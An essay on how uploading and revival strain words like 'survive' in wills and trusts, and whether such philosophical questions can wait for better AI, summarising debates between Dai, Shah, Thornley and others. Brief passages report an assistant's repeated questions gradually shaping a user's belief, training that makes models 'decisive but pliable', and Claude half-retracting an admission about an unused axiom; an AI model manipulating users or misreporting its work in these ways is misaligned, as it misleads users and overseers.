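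The same approach works in ordinary documents. American wills often let a husband inherit only if he outlives his wife by a fixed number of days, because after a car crash nobody may know who died first. Advance directives usually let the signer name a relative or friend to make decisions that the written instructions don't cover.

### Can lawyers manage without the philosophy?

A lawyer could reasonably argue that these cases pose no special problem. Wills and trusts have outlasted their makers for centuries, and courts have applied them without a theory of personal identity. The Supreme Court ruled on the Capato twins without having to decide what makes someone a father. House and Greenleaf Trust disagree about whether the revived person is the customer, but under either arrangement the money is supposed to reach whoever wakes up. The protector can decide whether to sign without knowing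 what survival is.

This is a strong reply for documents that a good lawyer has drafted, and it gives assistants something to copy. It is weaker where the drafter didn't foresee the problem, as in the Capatos' case, where the court's rule gave an answer but probably not the one the couple wanted. Courts can also refuse to apply a condition. An article on the website Biostasis discusses a will that gives Mary's gift to an animal charity if she interferes with the cryonics customer's preservation. A lawyer might want "interference" to include delay in calling the cryonics organisation, but a court would then have to decide how much delay counts, and might declare the condition void for uncertainty. A condition that depended on someone being "revived" by a technology that didn't exist when the will was written would run a similar risk.

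Appointing a protector gives someone the authority to make the decision but doesn't tell them what to decide. If a laboratory started two emulations of the customer at the same time, the protector could sign for both, one or neither, and the word "revived" would not help them choose. A drafter could add that any copies must share the money equally. But nobody has tested such a clause, or any other part of a revival trust, in a real revival, so the only evidence that these documents work is the judgment of the lawyers who write them.

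Many people who ask an assistant for a will won't have a lawyer. Anthropic found that some people with serious legal, medical or financial questions turned to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. The assistant drafts the will for these people, and it can use the lawyers' method. In the 45-year-old woman's will, it could suggest adding a sentence that names her sister to decide if it is ever unclear who has survived or who counts as a child. Since her sister may not be alive in 2066 either, the sentence should also name a successor.

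## Whether the problem can wait for later people and later AI

A woman who names her sister to decide who has survived is putting the question off until 2066. By then the sister may know people who have uploaded, and will probably have better AI to advise her than anyone has today. If putting questions off always worked, it would hardly matter how common concept breakdown became. An assistant could ask whoever had the right to decide, and leave anything nobody could decide yet to better-informed people with better AI. Christiano relied partly on this idea when he ranked such questions below alignment, and Wei Dai and Rohin Shah debated it at length in 2019.

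### Twenty questions a day

The argument began with an essay in which Dai presented the difficulty of philosophy as a source of risk from AI. He listed several ways things could still go well. In one, people build corrigible assistants, then use them to work through the philosophical questions. Shah was most optimistic about this one, as long as enough of the people overseeing the AI cared about getting the answers right, but he said he was very uncertain and hadn't thought about it enough.

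Dai replied that companies compete for customers, so assistants would end up doing what users demand, and users would need to be careful about philosophy too. Companies could agree to keep some choices away from users, but that would give them enormous power, and smaller firms might offer those choices anyway. Shah agreed that the power was a problem. He hoped that overseers would hold most of the power, and that governments would stop users from seriously harming anyone but themselves.

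Dai also doubted that asking would work, because in a fast-moving world an assistant might have to ask its user about a great many things, and the questions themselves might change what she values. Suppose an assistant takes 2,000 small actions a day. If one in 10,000 depends on a word that has no settled meaning, it asks her a question every five days. If one in a hundred does, it asks 20 questions a day, and at ten minutes each she would spend more than three hours answering them. Most people would soon start agreeing to the first option shown.

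Even careful people can decide differently in a hurry than they would with time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical in which the twentieth century runs ten times faster, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

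Questions can also distort answers gradually. Suppose a man has uploaded his mind and his daughter isn't sure whether he survived. Her assistant asks whether to forward the photographs to her father, whether her father should come to dinner on the screen, and whether to remind her of her father's birthday. After a year, the assistant asks her directly whether she thinks he survived. She says yes, but fifty earlier questions that assumed he did may have shaped her answer.

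Shah answered that these problems don't depend on AI. If a question would corrupt someone's values, it would presumably do so even if she thought of it herself. An overseer who worried about this could ask the assistant to help work out which questions are dangerous, and the assistant could hold those questions back until the work was done. He also asked why we don't already face similar risks, if the risks of this waiting period are too great to ignore.

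His first answer is right about a single question but weaker for a long series. The daughter would probably never have asked herself fifty questions that all called the upload her father, and a company could choose that wording for millions of people at once. Holding questions back works well when nothing has to happen in the meantime, but it doesn't help the woman at the clinic, who will die within weeks.

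Dai thought his objections applied especially to corrigible assistants. An AI that could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, or that consulted an idealised version of its users, might later undo the damage to their values. A corrigible assistant follows its users' current values, even if those have shifted. Shah asked why people couldn't use the corrigible assistant to help build the better kind of AI. Dai replied that working out what makes philosophical reasoning good, which he calls metaphilosophy, is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human ability, AI may not help much either. Any corruption of people's values before they switched to the better AI would probably be permanent.

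### Would AI widen the gap?

Shah then noticed that he had been treating two claims as one. The first is that technology advances faster than philosophy, which could be true with or without AI. The second is that AI makes the gap between them grow faster than it otherwise would. Only the second claim makes AI a reason to do more philosophy now. He thought he had probably accepted that claim in the past, but he was no longer sure.

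The second claim depends on how much AI speeds up each kind of work. Suppose that without AI, uploading would arrive in 40 years, and people would need 30 years of thought and argument to settle the meanings of the words it affects.

| What AI does | Uploading arrives after | Words settled after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 years | 30 years | Ready 10 years early |
| Speeds up both tenfold | 4 years | 3 years | Ready 1 year early |
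| Speeds up technology tenfold and philosophy fivefold | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years late |
| Speeds up only technology, tenfold | 4 years | 30 years | 26 years late |

In this example, philosophy has to progress at least seven and a half times faster to be ready in time. The table also assumes that courts, hospitals and families could absorb the results as quickly as philosophers produced them.

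Dai gave several reasons to expect philosophy to lag. Scientists can test ideas by experiment, so technology is less likely to go badly wrong when AI speeds it up. Philosophy has no such check, and the most obvious way to speed it up, training AI to imitate human philosophers, seemed risky to him. Science also has more text to learn from, he guessed at least ten times as much. Customers pay for technical ability, so companies would probably spend more on improving it.

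Shah replied that experiments are slow and yield little data, while a lot of philosophical writing is free on the internet, so philosophy might be easier to automate. He expected AI systems to have roughly the same mix of abilities as humans, because people would develop them in a somewhat similar way. He added that since humans are only just capable of philosophy, AI might have more room to improve on them in philosophy than in engineering. He also suggested that over the past few centuries, philosophical progress had improved the world faster than technology had put people in situations their values couldn't handle. He admitted this was weak evidence, because people whose values had gone wrong wouldn't notice.

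Neither persuaded the other, but both conceded something. Dai accepted that AI might develop philosophical ability without anyone planning it, as humans did for reasons nobody understands. He thought it risky to rely on that, because we might not be able to tell whether such an AI was helping us or misleading us. Shah called this a strong argument for Dai's position. He said he had no good arguments for his own optimism and had removed it from the newsletter in which he planned to summarise the essay.

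Concept breakdown complicates the dispute. Dai was mostly worried about getting philosophy wrong, but when neither the facts nor past usage settles whether a word applies, there may be no right answer for a better AI to discover. The AI could still show people what each choice would lead to, but someone would have to choose. This makes the task easier in one respect, since a parliament doesn't have to discover a deep truth before it acts. But there would also be no way to check the choice, a difficulty that Dai thought would hold philosophy back. People could settle on a meaning of "survive" mainly because it suited the clinics, and no experiment would show that they had made a mistake.

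### How well models do philosophy so far

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tested how well models judge philosophical arguments. More capable models were mostly better judges. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 did better than Opus 3, and the larger models in a family usually beat the smaller ones. The paper had considered that more capable models might be worse judges, because companies may train them harder to please users and safety training might make them less willing to question widely accepted ideas. Showing the models a few examples first made them reason more thoroughly, though it didn't prevent every failure.

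This supports Shah because it suggests that models' philosophical judgment improves as they get better in general. It doesn't settle whether that judgment improves as fast as engineering does, which is what he and Dai disagreed about.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who now works full-time on AI safety, has had a less encouraging experience with the models. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum had suggested using AI to write proofs in moral philosophy, since a proof is one of the few kinds of philosophical work that people can check. Thornley read two of Claude's proofs and found both poor. In one, Claude introduced an axiom it never used, nearly admitted this, tried to take the admission back, and then admitted it fully. Thornley didn't know which version of Claude had written them, and guessed that a model with more time to reason might do a little better. But he had also found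 language models surprisingly bad at other formal philosophy, such as following arguments and finding counterexamples.

Thornley suggested two explanations. Companies can automatically reward a model for a correct answer in mathematics, but this is much harder to do in philosophy. Models also learn from text that contains little bad mathematics but a huge amount of bad philosophy. If he is right, the abundance of philosophical writing on the internet, which Shah counted as an advantage, may be partly a handicap.

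In a test that Scientific American reported in June 2026, the best AI system solved six or seven out of ten mathematical problems, so its score was uncertain by only one problem. Philosophical arguments are harder to mark. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) gave a judge model fifteen criteria, including whether an argument's premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. A good argument that the emulation is the woman and a good argument that it isn't could score equally well on all of them.

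According to its subtitle, the same paper found that training models on moral arguments with their own judgments as the reward makes them "decisive but pliable". This would be a bad combination for someone deciding about a scan, because the assistant might give her a firm answer where there is none and then change it when she or the clinic objected.

### A map of every argument

Thornley still thinks philosophical questions can mostly wait, and he argued this with Dai on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2025. He agreed that the questions Dai listed were important but thought they were very hard to answer. In his view, a philosopher has to read at least ten papers to understand just one of them, and would probably have to write a book to answer it. She would probably not be very confident in her answer and would find it hard to convince other philosophers. Derek Parfit spent decades on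 *On What Matters*, trying to settle the main questions of ethics, and few philosophers came to agree with him.

Thornley would rather have help from corrigible assistants that don't push their own philosophical views. Someone could ask such an assistant a question and get every possible view, the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers working out a small part of this, and others can't fully trust their work because checking it takes almost as long as writing it.

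Dai replied that the map grows exponentially and nobody knows how much of it people need before they can answer a question. If each point gets three replies, the tenth round alone adds about 59,000 points. Somebody has to decide which branches to follow, and AI may not have the judgment to do that. Philosophers who have read the same papers still reach different conclusions. Dai expected many people to give up and let AI draw the conclusions, particularly if new technology kept raising urgent questions.

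A map of this kind seems better suited to a word that no longer has a clear meaning than to a question with a true answer that nobody has found yet. The woman at the clinic needs to see what each reading of "alive" would commit her to, and a short map might be enough for that. She doesn't need to know which theory of survival philosophers will accept in a hundred years. The rest of Dai's reply still applies to her, because the map has to exist and be reliable by the week she needs it.

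### When waiting goes wrong

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't just make AI safe and leave every other problem to it. Some problems arise before AI is able to solve them. Others arise later, but the chance to address them comes early.

Decisions about destructive scans could be in the first group. Suppose clinics scan 1,000 people a month, and people take three years to agree on whether this counts as survival. By then clinics will have scanned 36,000 people. If the public decides that it doesn't count, nobody can restore their brains. If the public decides that it does, other people will have died after refusing what most now regard as a rescue.

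Waiting would also influence the decision. Nearly all of the 36,000 uploads would sincerely say they had survived, and some would have jobs, friends and perhaps votes. The people who had refused would not be there to argue, so a legislature that waited for more experience of uploading would hear mostly from one side.

Another reason not to wait is that defaults set by the first large provider may be hard to change later. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that early decisions about technical protocols still shape the internet, and that the last major international agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill said the character companies give their AI systems could become "the personality of most of the world's workforce". Suppose the first company whose assistants deal with copies of people decides that whichever copy of a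 person logs in first speaks for all of them. The company could change that rule overnight. But if banks, hospitals and insurers have written their own forms around it, copies will have relied on it to buy houses and sign contracts, and some of them would lose a great deal if it changed.

People also find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whom it will favour. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might now prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share. Similarly, four grandchildren might easily agree today that copies of a person should split one share of an inheritance, but they would find it harder once three versions of one grandchild, Leo, each needed the money.

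People who wait in order to be careful can lose out to competitors. An actor who isn't sure what she would be consenting to by licensing a replica of herself could wait a few years to see how courts interpret such contracts, but a studio can hire someone who will sign today. She may therefore lose work if she follows an assistant's advice to wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a race to the bottom, in which the least scrupulous get ahead and others lower their standards to keep up.

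### When waiting works

Waiting works best when few people use a technology. If ten people a year in a country have their minds uploaded, a judge can spend months on each disputed will, and a mistake affects one family. By the time there are ten thousand a year, lawyers will have precedents to follow and people will know which words cause trouble. The question of brain death took decades to settle, and this was manageable partly because it affected few patients.

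Waiting also works when the next step can be undone. The woman who wrote a will this year can rewrite it for as long as she is alive and competent. An executor who doesn't know whether an emulation owns a house can keep up the repairs and refuse to sell it until a court rules. Even the choice at the clinic might become less final if good brain preservation were available. Instead of deciding this month, the woman there could live out her last weeks and have her brain preserved after death, leaving someone she trusts to decide about a scan, perhaps twenty years later. This would cost money, and nobody knows whether a preserved brain keeps everything that matters. It would also be no comfort to someone who thinks she dies when her living brain stops.

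Courts and legislatures can make waiting safer by acting early, even if they leave the philosophical question open. California's rules against vague replica contracts, for example, partly protect the hesitant actor. A parliament could freeze for two years the estate of anyone who has a destructive scan, or forbid anyone to start a second copy until it has passed a law on ownership. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly propose an agreement that nobody sends settlement probes beyond the solar system until people have had time to think.

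MacAskill and Moorhouse also name problems that can reasonably wait. There is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better. Technology that changes people's preferences will probably come late, so preparing for it now has limited value, though they would still like a few people to develop expertise in it. They treat digital minds differently, because the chance to act may close before very capable AI can help. This may be because companies can already copy AI systems, while uploading people still depends on slow work in neuroscience.

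### Problems that nobody in charge can see

Even if the problem can't wait, the people with the power to act may not take an interest in it. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to release an AI, or let others release one, until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so they may go ahead without noticing it. Solving legible problems can therefore do harm, because it removes reasons to delay release and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

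One commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that leaders would stop even for problems they understood. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter guessed that competition would push leaders to release a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the commenters are right, making a problem legible gains less time than Dai hopes, though it could still lead to a law or a better default.

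The commenter who brought up the Pentagon contract also asked which philosophical problems people couldn't postpone if they had a corrigible AI. Dai pointed to his worry that human morality itself might go badly wrong. The commenter took this to be a question of who gets to correct the AI, since public pressure could replace a right answer with a wrong one. An assistant that follows majority opinion about copies would face the same pressure.

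Concept breakdown is easy to understand but hard to see as a safety problem. Anyone can follow the story of the woman at the clinic, but no company would delay a product because of it. Actors got people to notice the problem with replicas by going on strike. The first people with a stake in uploading would be a few dying patients and their families, who have no union to press their case.

In a later essay, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai lists the problems he has tried to explain over the years and finds it hard not to feel somewhat hopeless about making them all clear to the people who need to understand them. One source of hope, he writes, is that future AI advisers might understand them. But many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy, and he and Shah could not agree on whether they would be.

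### What to pay for now

Someone who thinks such cases are remote should put almost all their effort into making assistants honest and corrigible. The drug example is the best argument for this. If AI will soon lay out every argument about survival, a book on personal identity written this year will be useful only until then. But even Christiano would have kept a few people working on how human values might go wrong. The easiest way to guard against this view being wrong is to test whether models notice when a user's word has two defensible readings, since an assistant that doesn't notice won't ask which one the user means.

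If transformative AI would soon make such cases routine, the most urgent work is whatever will take years however clever AI becomes. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start designing institutions for the rights of digital beings now, and to build AI tools that help groups reason and decide. Tests of AI's philosophical ability are also urgent, because companies can more easily improve what they can measure. Dai goes further and thinks unsolved philosophical problems are another reason to pause or stop AI development. Thornley would see the difficulty of these problems as a reason to slow down if solving them first would greatly improve the future, but he expects later AI to help enough that solving them first wouldn't make that much difference.

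Someone who thinks smaller cases are already common has less reason to fund philosophy and more reason to fund lawyers and social scientists. Lawyers could draft standard clauses for wills and replica contracts. Social scientists could count the cases in real conversations and ask people like the man with Iris what they had meant. This work would be useful within a year or two, even if no one ever uploads their mind.

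Dai and Thornley disagree about whether the problems can wait, but both think it is valuable to explain them to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public. Dai now wants philosophers to start with this instead of attacking the hard questions directly. Thornley values it mainly because it makes people more likely to use future AI to solve the problems. He doubts that it would slow AI development.

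Philosophers have few incentives to do this work. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told Dai that perhaps 50 philosophers engage with AI safety or effective altruism, and that there was little sign that AI developers wanted such work or would use it. He splits his research time about evenly between essays on how AI progress scales and more philosophical questions. The essays get more response from readers, and progress on them is easier to show, but he suspects that the philosophy is generally more important.
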